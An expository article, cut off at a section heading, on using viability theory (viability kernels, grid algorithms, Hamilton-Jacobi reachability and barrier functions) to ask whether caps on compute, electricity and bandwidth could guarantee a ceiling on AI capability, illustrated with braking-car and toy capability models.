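# Viability kernels and resource limits on AI capability growth

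## Background: capability growth, resource limits and viability theory

Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how to keep a changing system within given limits. Given a description of how the system can change and a list of conditions it must never break, a mathematician works out the starting points from which someone can keep to those conditions forever. The set of those starting points is called the viability kernel. Ecologists and economists have used the theory to study fisheries and markets, and engineers use closely related methods to keep aircraft from colliding. In artificial intelligence, the theory would bear on what we can conclude for certain about how capable AI becomes if governments or companies cap the computing power, electricity and bandwidth used to develop it.

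Few people doubt that less computing power would slow AI progress, other things being equal, but guaranteeing a limit on capability is harder. A guarantee would require proving, from stated assumptions, a statement such as "if research computing stays below this level, capability stays below that level until this date". The main assumptions are that someone knows the law by which resources turn into capability, at least well enough to bound it, and that someone can set the resources.

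### What goes into AI capability

The main input is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out. Training compute is what a developer spends on producing one model. Research compute is what its staff spend on experiments, which increasingly includes running AI agents that write code and try out ideas themselves. Developers also spend a great deal on inference, the running of finished models for customers. The same chips can often do all of this work, so a company under a cap on its total compute could still speed up its research by taking chips away from its customers. The split matters enough that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes it among three measurements that the company, which develops the Claude models, wants the public to be able to follow. (The other two are the share of AI research that AI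 performs and the oversight of AI agents.)

Electricity limits how many chips can run at once. For example, a site with 100 megawatts available for chips can run 100,000 chips that draw one kilowatt each. But newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy, so the same power supply supports more compute with each generation of hardware.

A chip can process only the data that have reached it. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move from memory into the processor, and network bandwidth is the rate at which they move between chips. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange intermediate results, and they sit idle when the network is too slow. When a trained model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Operations per second are therefore an imperfect measure of a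 chip's performance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that gains in inference performance can be much larger than raw arithmetic speed suggests. A cap on operations per second alone may therefore allow growth that its drafters did not intend.

According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the growth was roughly sixfold. These figures describe additions, and the total stock of compute would keep rising even if the additions stopped growing. A limit on purchases of new chips is therefore much weaker than a limit on the chips in use.

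Algorithms are the hardest input to cap, because they are ideas. Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a fixed amount of compute achieves, and a common way to bring it together with hardware is a single product:

E = A × C

Here C is the physical compute used to train a model, A is algorithmic efficiency (how much more a unit of compute achieves now than it did in some base year), and E is effective compute. As a simplification, capability rises by the same amount each time E grows by the same factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that A grows about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. If C stayed constant and A kept growing at that rate, E would be six times larger after one year and 36 times larger after two. On these assumptions, freezing the size of training runs would slow capability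 growth but come nowhere near stopping it.

The assumption that A would keep up its pace might fail under a cap that also covered research compute, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. How much A would slow is disputed. A feedback loop has the opposite effect. More capable models are better at AI research, which raises A and makes the next models more capable. Because of this loop, today's rate of progress is a poor guide to next year's, and a bound on capability has to account for the loop as well as the individual inputs.

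Models also need training data, such as text, code and problems whose answers a program can check, and a shortage of it would limit capability at any level of compute. But developers can use compute to have models produce new training material, so data and compute can partly substitute for each other.

### Measuring capability

A ceiling on capability presupposes a scale. Single tests, or benchmarks, serve badly over long periods. As Ho and colleagues point out, a weak model and an extremely weak one may both score zero on a hard test, which then gives no way to tell them apart, and most tests saturate at the other end within months or years. Their remedy is a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one line. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model with capability c on a benchmark with difficulty d and slope s is

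score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores one half, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, which is possible because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or training compute, so the resulting scale is suitable for studying both relationships.

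Epoch AI maintains the scale, which is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fixed its arbitrary zero point and units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

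Epoch AI fits a straight line to the thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that set the record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the older, non-reasoning models. If 5 points still meant a doubling of the time horizon, at 14 points a year the horizon would grow about sevenfold annually.

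The latest scores are above the trend line. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, compared with a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending the trend to that date gives about 168, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new record is at the upper edge of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but also that this is one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

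The index has weaknesses that matter more for a guarantee than for a trend line. Developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The scale also shifts slightly whenever Epoch AI adds results. A change of statistical method in autumn 2026 shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, which is nearly four weeks of progress at the current trend. A law with a ceiling of, say, 180 would therefore have to specify the version of the index.

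### The origins of viability theory

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began viability theory in 1976 by trying to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. He represented necessity as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy at every instant to survive, and chance as the possibility of several futures from any given state, with no law or even probabilities to determine which one occurs.

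Viability theory models change with differential inclusions. An ordinary differential equation, x′ = f(x), gives exactly one rate of change for each state x. A differential inclusion, x′ ∈ F(x), gives a set F(x) of rates, and the system may follow any of them. The set can represent the choices available to someone controlling the system, or uncertainty about how the system works. Aubin wanted to model ecosystems and economies, where it is often unclear who, if anyone, is in control. In a typical fishery problem, the fish stock must stay above a floor and the fleet must earn enough to stay in business. The analyst looks for the combinations of stock and fleet size from which some schedule of catches can meet both constraints indefinitely. In economics, the constraints often come from scarcity, since people cannot consume more than is available. Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) was the first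 full treatment of the subject, and he applied it to economics in a 1997 book.

A car braking before a wall is an everyday example of this kind of reasoning. The wall is 40 metres away, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second each second. From a speed v, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it needs 25 metres, so the driver can still avoid the wall. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) it needs just over 56 metres, so a crash is already unavoidable even though the car has not yet hit the wall. The highest speed from which the driver can stop within 40 metres is about 25 metres per second (91 km/h).

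Three terms describe this situation. The state is the list of quantities that, together with the inputs, determines what the system does next. For the car, these are its distance from the wall and its speed. The control input is a quantity that someone can set over time, such as the pressure on the brake. The constraint set is the set of acceptable states, which for the car are those in which it is short of the wall. For AI, the state might comprise capability, compute and the current rate of growth, the control input might be a cap on research compute, and the constraint set might be all states with capability below some ceiling. An ECI score alone is probably not enough to describe the whole state, just as distance alone is not enough for the car, because two companies whose best models both score 174 may have very different stocks of chips and research under way.

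A forecaster watching the car would estimate where it will be in two seconds, given how people usually drive. Someone working on optimisation would look for the best way to stop, perhaps the quickest or the most comfortable. A viability theorist would ask whether there is any way to stop in time, and from which states it is already too late to stop. Epoch AI's trend line is a forecast. It gives an ECI of about 170 for the end of 2026, assuming developers carry on much as before, and it doesn't show what would happen if they had to halve their research compute.

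The example also shows how much a guarantee depends on its assumptions. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, and the slower car would then need 50 metres to stop. Even on a dry road, a driver who takes one second to react travels 20 metres before braking, so the car needs 45 metres in total and hits the wall. Nobody has measured how quickly AI capability growth can be slowed.

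### The debate on pacing

The question became practical in 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies began to call for ways to pace frontier AI, meaning to choose deliberately how fast its capability advances. On 28 July they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison, a software developer, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Their concern was competition. Axios' *AI labs face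 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among developers that progress may soon have to slow, and that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

Proposals since then differ in what they would limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, among other options, rules on how companies divide their compute. In viability theory, such rules restrict a control input. Pachocki has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, together with other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. These limits define a constraint set whose boundary moves outward as oversight improves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan,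 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss alone would therefore not restrict the capability developers gain at that stage.

Little work applies viability theory to AI capability growth. Aubin's 1996 book on neural networks dealt with the networks themselves, not with the growth of capability across an industry. No published work appears to compute a viability kernel for AI capability under resource caps. The nearest attempt is a paper by Jafari and co-authors that derives a ceiling on the rate of improvement from limits on power, compute and bandwidth. Computing such a kernel today requires assuming a law of growth, so the result would only illustrate that law's consequences and would be no more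 reliable than the law itself.

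## What a viability kernel is and how it is computed

If we knew the law by which resources turn into capability, we could compute the viability kernel. For a very small model, we could do this by hand. For larger models, a computer has to approximate the continuous range of states with a finite grid of points. This approximation can misclassify dangerous states as safe, which is an especially bad error when the kernel is meant to provide a guarantee.

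### The formal definition

Write x for the state and u for the control input. The law of change is

x′ = f(x, u), with u ∈ U(x)

where f gives the rate of change and U(x) is the set of inputs available in state x. That set can depend on the state: brakes can slow a moving car but cannot push a stationary one backwards. The rates f(x, u) for all available u together make up the set F(x) of a differential inclusion.

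For a constraint set K, the viability kernel is

Viab(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : at least one course of inputs gives a path that starts at x₀ and has x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0}

A state is in the viability kernel if at least one course of inputs would keep the system in K forever. Staying in K therefore still depends on someone choosing the right inputs. If every possible course of inputs must keep the system in K, the result is a smaller set, the invariance kernel. A state from which the system can stay in K for a thousand years but no longer is outside the viability kernel.

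The kernel can be empty. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, calls K a repeller in that case, because the system eventually leaves K from every starting point. It may still take a long time to leave, and the exit time measures how long:

τ(x₀) = the longest time, over all courses of inputs, that a path from x₀ stays in K

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), which applies viability theory to the supervision of AI agents, defines the exit time of a single path as the first moment the path is outside K. The quantity τ is the largest exit time that any choice of inputs can achieve, and it is infinite for a state in the kernel. A related set, the finite-horizon kernel, contains the states from which the system can stay in K up to some fixed date. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, point out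 that the finite-horizon kernel can be useful when the ordinary kernel is empty. A law meant to keep capability below a ceiling until 2030 would need only the finite-horizon kernel.

### The test at the boundary

Nobody can check the definition directly, because that would mean trying infinitely many ways of choosing inputs over an infinite time. A theorem that goes back to Mitio Nagumo replaces this search with a test at each point on the boundary of K, where at least one available velocity must not point out of K. Points inside K need no test, because the system can move a short distance in any direction from them without leaving K.

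"Not pointing out" has an exact meaning. A velocity w passes at the point x if

lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of distance(x + hw, K) / h = 0

In words, there are arbitrarily short steps along w that miss K by an amount negligible compared with the length of the step. The velocities that pass form a set T_K(x), the contingent cone, and Nagumo's condition is

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K

Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, give the general version. If K is closed and the sets F(x) are bounded, closed and convex and do not suddenly grow as x changes slightly, a viable path starts from every state in K exactly when the condition holds. For a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, with g smooth and its gradient nonzero on the boundary, the condition is that wherever g(x) = 0, some available input u gives ∇g(x) · f(x, u) ≤ 0, so that g does not rise.

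The braking car fails the test if K is defined only as "short of the wall". A car that reaches the wall with any speed left is moving into it however hard the driver brakes, because braking directly changes only the speed. A ceiling on capability would fail in the same way if a compute cap could change only the rate of progress, because tightening the cap would be too late once capability was at the ceiling and still rising.

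When K fails, one looks for a smaller set that passes. Under similar technical conditions, Aubin shows that the viability kernel is the largest closed subset of K that does. For the car, with distance d from the wall, speed v and braking a of at most 8 metres per second each second, the candidate is the set where g = v² − 16d ≤ 0. Since d′ = −v and v′ = −a,

g′ = −2va + 16v = 2v(8 − a)

Under full braking (a = 8), g stays constant and the car moves along the boundary of the set until it stops exactly at the wall. If the car brakes any less, g rises and the car leaves the set.

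The regulation map assigns to each state in the kernel the inputs that keep the system in the kernel. Well inside the kernel, the driver may brake as much or as little as they like, but on the boundary the map allows only full braking. In a model that moves in discrete steps, any sequence of inputs from the regulation map keeps the system in the kernel forever, but Aubin warns that this can fail in continuous time.

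### A kernel worked out by hand

A toy model shows the procedure. Capability c is a whole number from 0 to 5 and speed v is a whole number from 0 to 3, so there are 24 states. At each step, someone can raise v by one, lower it by one, or leave it unchanged, and c then rises by the new v. From c = 1 and v = 2, written (1,2), the next state can be (2,1), (3,2) or (4,3). The constraint is c ≤ 5. The numbers don't describe any real AI system.

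Computing the kernel means repeatedly deleting every state that has no successor among the remaining states, until a pass deletes nothing.

The first pass deletes (5,3), (4,3) and (5,2), leaving 21 states. The lowest possible next speed from (5,3) or (4,3) is 2, which takes c to 7 or 6 respectively. From (5,2) the lowest is 1, which takes c to 6. The second pass deletes (3,3), because slowing to speed 2 leads to (5,2), which is already deleted, and keeping speed 3 takes c to 6. The third pass deletes nothing, so the kernel has 20 states.

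| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3 | safe | safe | safe | lost, pass 2 | lost, pass 1 | lost, pass 1 |
| v = 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | lost, pass 1 |
| v = 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| v = 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

All four lost states satisfy the constraint. An inspector who looked only at capability would find nothing wrong at (3,3), where c is two below the ceiling, although a breach is at most two steps away. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call such states unviable and also record which pairs of state and action preserve viability, which is the regulation map in another form. In the toy model, there are 51 possible moves from the 20 safe states, and 36 of them stay in the kernel. Of the other 15, seven exceed the ceiling immediately and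 eight lead to one of the four lost states. A rule that checked only whether the next step stayed under the ceiling would permit those eight.

Now forbid speed 0, so that capability must rise by at least one at every step. There are 18 states to begin with, and successive passes leave 14, 11, 8, 5, 2 and finally none. The kernel is empty at the sixth pass. This table gives the pass that deletes each state:

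| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| v = 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| v = 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reason is easiest to see with the states drawn as points and the moves as arrows. According to *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026), the kernel of a finite system consists of the states from which some path inside K reaches a cycle, since an endless path through finitely many states must repeat one. With speed 0 available, a state such as (5,0) can follow itself, which is a cycle of length one. Without speed 0, capability rises at every step, so no state can recur.

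The table also gives exit times. A state deleted on pass n can stay within the ceiling for n − 1 steps, so (0,1) has an exit time of five steps. The states left after k passes are those from which the system can stay in K for at least k steps. Stopping the calculation early therefore gives a valid finite-horizon kernel, but it may be a poor estimate of the infinite-horizon one. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method for learning these shrinking sets one after another from recorded data, and proves that the sequence converges under its assumptions.

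Removing one of the four speeds turned a large kernel into an empty one. In a model of AI capability growth, the equivalent question would be whether the tightest available limits stop growth or only slow it.

### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

In most models the state varies continuously, so no table can list every value. The mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, a co-author of Aubin's, devised the standard way to extend the deletion procedure to these models. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes it as follows.

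First, cover K with a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance h of some grid point. Choose a short time step Δt and a finite list of inputs. Then, for each grid point x and input u, estimate where the system will be after one step by moving in a straight line to x + f(x, u)Δt. This estimate rarely lands on a grid point, so count as a successor every grid point y that is close enough:

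distance(y, x + f(x, u)Δt) ≤ h + (Ml/2)(Δt)²

The first term on the right allows for the gaps in the grid, and the second for the curvature of the real path. If M is the highest speed at which the state can move, and f changes by at most l for each unit of movement, the path's acceleration is at most Ml, and a straight line misses it by at most Ml(Δt)²/2. The computer then deletes points without surviving successors, as in the toy model. The grid is finite, so the deletions must end. Saint-Pierre proved that the result converges to the true kernel as h and Δt shrink to zero together in the right way.

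The step-by-step rule has to approximate the continuous law, not just resemble it. Aubin's example is the S-shaped growth curve x′ = rx(1 − x), which stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there. The rule x → rx(1 − x) has the same right-hand side but can leave that interval. With r = 5, it takes 0.5 to 1.25 in one step. For r above 4, its kernel in the interval is a Cantor set, a set of isolated-looking points that contains no interval. A proper approximation adds a small change to the current value, so with r = 5 a step of 0.1 takes 0.5 to 0.625. Anyone who turned a continuous model of AI progress into a table of annual changes would need to check for this mistake.

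Kittel and colleagues applied the algorithm to a simple model of the world economy and climate with three state variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. Carbon could rise no more than 345 billion tonnes above the pre-industrial level, and output could not fall below 40 trillion dollars a year. Governments could halve the basic rate of economic growth, from 3 to 1.5 per cent, or use subsidies to make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels. The model stays within both limits without any policy from some starting states, but from others it can do so only if governments keep intervening, because the available subsidies are too weak to end the use of fossil fuels. A cap on AI research compute might likewise be needed, and comparing the kernel with and without the cap would show whether it was needed for a few years or permanently.

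Kittel and colleagues faced two technical difficulties that also arise in models of AI growth. First, output and knowledge have no upper limit, but a grid has to be finite. They therefore replaced each quantity x with x/(m + x), which maps all values from zero to infinity into the range from 0 to 1 and gives the finest resolution near the chosen value m. Second, the model's state changed thousands of times faster in some regions than in others, so they rescaled time to make the speed roughly uniform. Rescaling leaves the paths, and therefore the kernel, unchanged, but it changes exit times, which an analyst would have to convert back into years.

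### When the grid hides a danger

Convergence describes what happens as the grid becomes infinitely fine. At any finite resolution, the algorithm's allowance for gaps between grid points can add successors that the true system does not have. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, note that the computed kernel may neither contain the true one nor lie within it, and that it may include unsafe states.

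If the ceiling is 200 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and capability still grows by 4 points a year under the tightest available limits, the true kernel is empty. From the current record of 174, capability passes the ceiling within six and a half years. An algorithm with monthly steps and a grid point at each whole number gives a different result. Capability grows from 200 to 200.33 in a month, and the nearest grid point, 200, is within the allowance of 0.5, so the algorithm treats 200 as its own successor and never deletes it. The same happens at every other grid point, so the computed kernel wrongly includes them all, as if capability could stay below the ceiling for ever.

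Halving the spacing to 0.5 reduces the allowance to 0.25, which is less than a month's growth, and the false result disappears. The exit time is still wrong because each step now moves half a point, so the computed path reaches the ceiling after 52 months instead of 78. Shortening the time step without refining the grid makes the result worse. With daily steps, growth is about 0.01 points per step, which is too small to distinguish from no growth even on the finer grid. The spacing has to shrink faster than the time step, which is the "right way" that the convergence theorem requires.

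For a safety guarantee, errors must be on the cautious side. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014), in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, insist that an approximation must at least exclude every state from which no input can maintain safety. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, achieve this by treating the grid error as a disturbance that an opponent chooses. If every state in a cell is within r of its grid point, and the one-step law f magnifies differences by at most a factor L, they replace the law by

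xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + vₖ, with every component of vₖ between −Lr and Lr

A state survives a pass only if, for every possible v, some input leads to a surviving state. The result is a robust kernel, which guarantees that from any state in the cell around a surviving grid point, some input keeps the system among the surviving cells. In the ECI example with whole-number spacing, the opponent may add half a point each month. Capability then rises by at least 0.83 points a month, so the procedure correctly deletes every state.

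This caution can be excessive. If the limits could stop growth completely but not reverse it, every state up to 200 would be safe. But an opponent who can add even 0.01 points a month would eventually push capability over the ceiling, so the robust kernel would be empty however fine the grid. Liniger and Lygeros state that their kernel converges to the true one as the cells shrink, and the two got closer in their racing problem, but this simple growth model is an exception. A finite horizon solves the problem. Over ten years, monthly errors of 0.01 add up to 1.2 points, so the method would certify every starting value up to 198.8 for that period.

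### The cost of more dimensions

Each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points for each of five quantities, the grid has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ points. Storing one yes-or-no answer per point takes only 1.25 gigabytes, but testing 20 inputs at every point means 200 billion checks on each pass. A sixth quantity multiplies both the storage and the number of checks by 100. Aubin puts the practical limit at four or five dimensions, and Kaynama and Oishi at three or four. A model that tracked capability, algorithmic efficiency, chips, electricity and the pace of research would have five dimensions, which is at the top of Aubin's range and above Kaynama and Oishi's.

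Liniger and Lygeros report how long such a calculation takes in practice. They raced miniature cars, about 10 centimetres long, around a track 37 centimetres wide. Their state had four components: two for position, one for heading and one for which of 129 combinations of speed and turning the car was using. With points 4 centimetres apart, the grid had 65.5 million points, and a quad-core computer took five hours to compute the ordinary kernel and nearly 44 hours to compute the robust one. On a grid of 157 million points, the times were 12 hours and more than four and a half days. About 35 per cent of the grid points on the track belonged to the ordinary kernel. Once the cars were moving, the planner could use the kernel to discard doomed manoeuvres at once, which cut its typical computing time from 44 milliseconds to about one.

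In simulation, even cars that used the robust kernel on the finer grid were off the track for 6 of 10,000 time steps, compared with 10 for cars that used no kernel. The kernel came from a simplified model in which a car changes speed instantly, and its guarantee did not extend to the more realistic equations that the simulated cars followed.

Some methods avoid the limit on dimensions, but only for problems with special structure. Kaynama and colleagues handled a twelve-dimensional aircraft problem by testing randomly chosen directions instead of a grid. Their method requires a linear law of change and a convex constraint set. Taking logarithms helps by turning the product of algorithmic efficiency and physical compute into a sum, but the feedback from capability to the pace of research will generally remain nonlinear.

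Another option is to split a problem into smaller ones, but each smaller problem may have a solution when the original has none. Kaynama and Oishi give an example in which two quantities follow x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = x₂ − u, and both quantities and u must stay between −1 and 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, u = −1 keeps the first quantity within bounds and u = 1 keeps the second within bounds, but no single u does both. The same problem could arise if one cap on compute had to satisfy two separate requirements.

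### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Instead of sorting states into safe and unsafe, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each. Choose a function m(x) that measures the margin of safety, positive inside K and negative outside. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have, if someone chooses the inputs to make that smallest margin as large as possible:

V(x) = max over inputs of min over time of m(x(t))

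The kernel is the set where V(x) ≥ 0. In a model with discrete steps, V satisfies

V(x) = min{m(x), max over u of V(next state)}

which says that the worst moment is either now or later. A computer starts with V = m and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. In continuous time with a final date, the corresponding condition is a partial differential equation, named after the mathematicians William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi:

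min{m(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u)} = 0

In the toy model with speed 0 allowed, a natural margin is m = 5 − c. If the same rules continue to apply above the ceiling, (3,3) starts with a margin of 2. The best course takes c to 5, then to 6, where it stops, so V = −1. The value is −3 for (5,3) and 2 for (0,3). The kernel is unchanged, but the values also show how serious each breach would be. An unavoidable overshoot of one point might call for a different response from an overshoot of three.

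The values are reliable only once the calculation has converged. After one pass, (3,3) has V = 0 and still looks safe, but the second pass lowers its value to −1. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) explains that a calculation that starts by counting too many states as safe reaches the viability kernel if it converges, but that until then it can still reclassify states with positive values as unsafe.

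Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually work on a grid as well, so they have the same computing demands, and Tabbara and colleagues point out that the usual solvers do not account for the grid error either. Their method calculates a lower and an upper bound on V for every cell, though the upper bound requires a finite list of inputs. If the lower bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is negative, no available input can prevent failure, and the method gives a time by which failure must occur. Where the bounds have different signs, the method splits the cell and recalculates the bounds, which concentrates the computation near the boundary of the kernel. They tested the method on five systems with up to five dimensions.

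### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids the grid. An analyst guesses a smooth function B such that every state with B(x) ≥ 0 lies in K, then proves that wherever B is zero, some available input keeps B from falling. This applies Nagumo's test to the set where B ≥ 0. If the proof succeeds, that set lies inside the viability kernel. Teaching slides from the French engineering school ENSTA Bretagne (2015) give a closely related theorem with the signs reversed.

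For the car, B = 16d − v² works and describes the kernel exactly. A more cautious guess, B = 10d − v², also works, because its rate of change, B′ = 2va − 10v, is positive under full braking. At 40 metres from the wall, it certifies speeds up to 20 metres per second, although the car can stop from about 25. A car travelling at 22 metres per second there is therefore safe but not certified. An over-optimistic guess, B = 20d − v², fails the test, since even full braking gives B′ = −4v.

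Engineers often want a controller to act before the system is at the boundary. A control barrier function therefore has to satisfy a condition throughout the set:

∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αB(x) for some available u

where α is a positive constant. B may fall, but no faster than in proportion to its current value, so it never drops below zero. With B = 10d − v² and α = 1, a car 40 metres from the wall need not brake at 15 metres per second. At 19 it must brake by about 4 metres per second each second, and at 20 by 5. A computer can apply such a rule from moment to moment, changing the driver's chosen input only when the inequality requires it.

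A stricter version, the barrier certificate, requires that B not fall at the boundary under any input, which proves that no choice of inputs can take the system out of the set. Kaynama and Oishi explain that efficient software can search for certificates when the law of change and the constraints are polynomials. But the search isn't guaranteed to find one, even for a simple system. So a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe, whereas a negative upper bound from Tabbara and colleagues' method does.

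Barrier functions are useful when the law of change is uncertain, because a cautious one can remain valid even if the estimated law is somewhat wrong. The cautious function for the car, B = 10d − v², passes the test with any brakes that can slow the car by at least 5 metres per second each second, so it remains valid if the engineer assumed 8 and the true figure is as low as 5. The exact function, B = 16d − v², fails if the brakes are any weaker than 8. Neither function works on the wet road, where the brakes can slow the car by only 4.

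## How the guarantee depends on who chooses the inputs

One driver controls the car's brakes, so a state from which the car can stop is safe as long as that driver wants to stop. AI capability depends on several parties. A regulator might cap research compute, while a developer decides how much of the allowance to use and what to use it for. The viability kernel contains every state from which capability could stay below a ceiling if all the parties made the right choices, including those who would rather see capability rise. Being in the kernel therefore doesn't guarantee that capability will stay bounded.

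### Three kernels

Let u be the regulator's input and v everything else that affects growth, such as the developer's decisions. The law of change is then x′ = f(x, u, v), and the kernels differ in how they treat u and v:

Viab(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : for some u(·) and some v(·), x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0}

Rob(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : for some strategy for u, and every v(·), x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0}

Inv(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : for every u(·) and every v(·), x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0}

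Here u(·) is a whole course of inputs over time, and a strategy is a rule for choosing u as events unfold. Rob(K) is the robust kernel and Inv(K) is the invariance kernel. The viability kernel contains the robust kernel, which contains the invariance kernel.

The input v can be something that nobody chooses. Aubin uses "control" only for a parameter that an identified actor commands. He uses "tyche", after the Greek goddess of chance, for a disturbance that nobody commands and that follows no statistical pattern. An unexpected algorithmic discovery would be a tyche. If all the inputs are tyches, nobody can choose a strategy, and only the invariance kernel can support a guarantee.

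The distinctions disappear when the system has no inputs. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, note that if each state has only one possible future, the states from which at least one path stays in K are the same as those from which all paths do. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, give an example in which the state circles the centre of a square. With no inputs, the kernel is the largest disc that fits inside the square, because any path that starts farther out crosses an edge.

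Even without inputs, a law can allow several futures, and *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* points out that invariance then depends on what happens outside K. Suppose K is the set x ≤ 0, and x does not change there. If the law outside K is x′ = √x, a system at x = 0 may stay there forever or follow x = t²/4 and leave. If the law outside K is x′ = x, the system can only stay. The two laws are identical inside K, but K is invariant only under the second. A growth law fitted only to capabilities below a ceiling could therefore establish viability but not invariance, unless we also assume that the law changes smoothly enough at the ceiling to rule out such branching.

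### A cap that someone has to tighten

A variant of the 24-state toy model shows how much the kernels can differ. Capability c again runs from 0 to 5, and the constraint is c ≤ 5. The other quantity is now a cap b, from 0 to 3, on growth per step. At each step the regulator lowers the cap by one or leaves it alone, and the developer then raises capability by any whole number up to the new cap. The numbers are again illustrative.

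| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3 | robust | robust | robust | viable only | viable only | viable only |
| b = 2 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust | viable only |
| b = 1 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust |
| b = 0 | invariant | invariant | invariant | invariant | invariant | invariant |

If the developer cooperates, all 24 states are viable, because the developer can always choose not to grow. This includes (5,3), where capability is at the ceiling and the cap allows three more points. Every state would still be viable with a cap of 300, so the viability kernel doesn't indicate whether the cap is useful.

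If the developer takes all the growth allowed, the cap acts as speed did in the original toy model, and the robust kernel consists of the same 20 states. The regulator needs to leave room for capability to grow while it lowers the cap. From (2,3), lowering the cap to 2 lets capability rise to 4, lowering it to 1 lets capability rise to 5, and lowering it to 0 stops the growth.

If the regulator might also fail to act, only the six states with a cap of zero are safe. Any positive cap on annual growth, however low, eventually lets capability exceed the ceiling unless the regulator tightens it.

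### Who moves first, and who sees what

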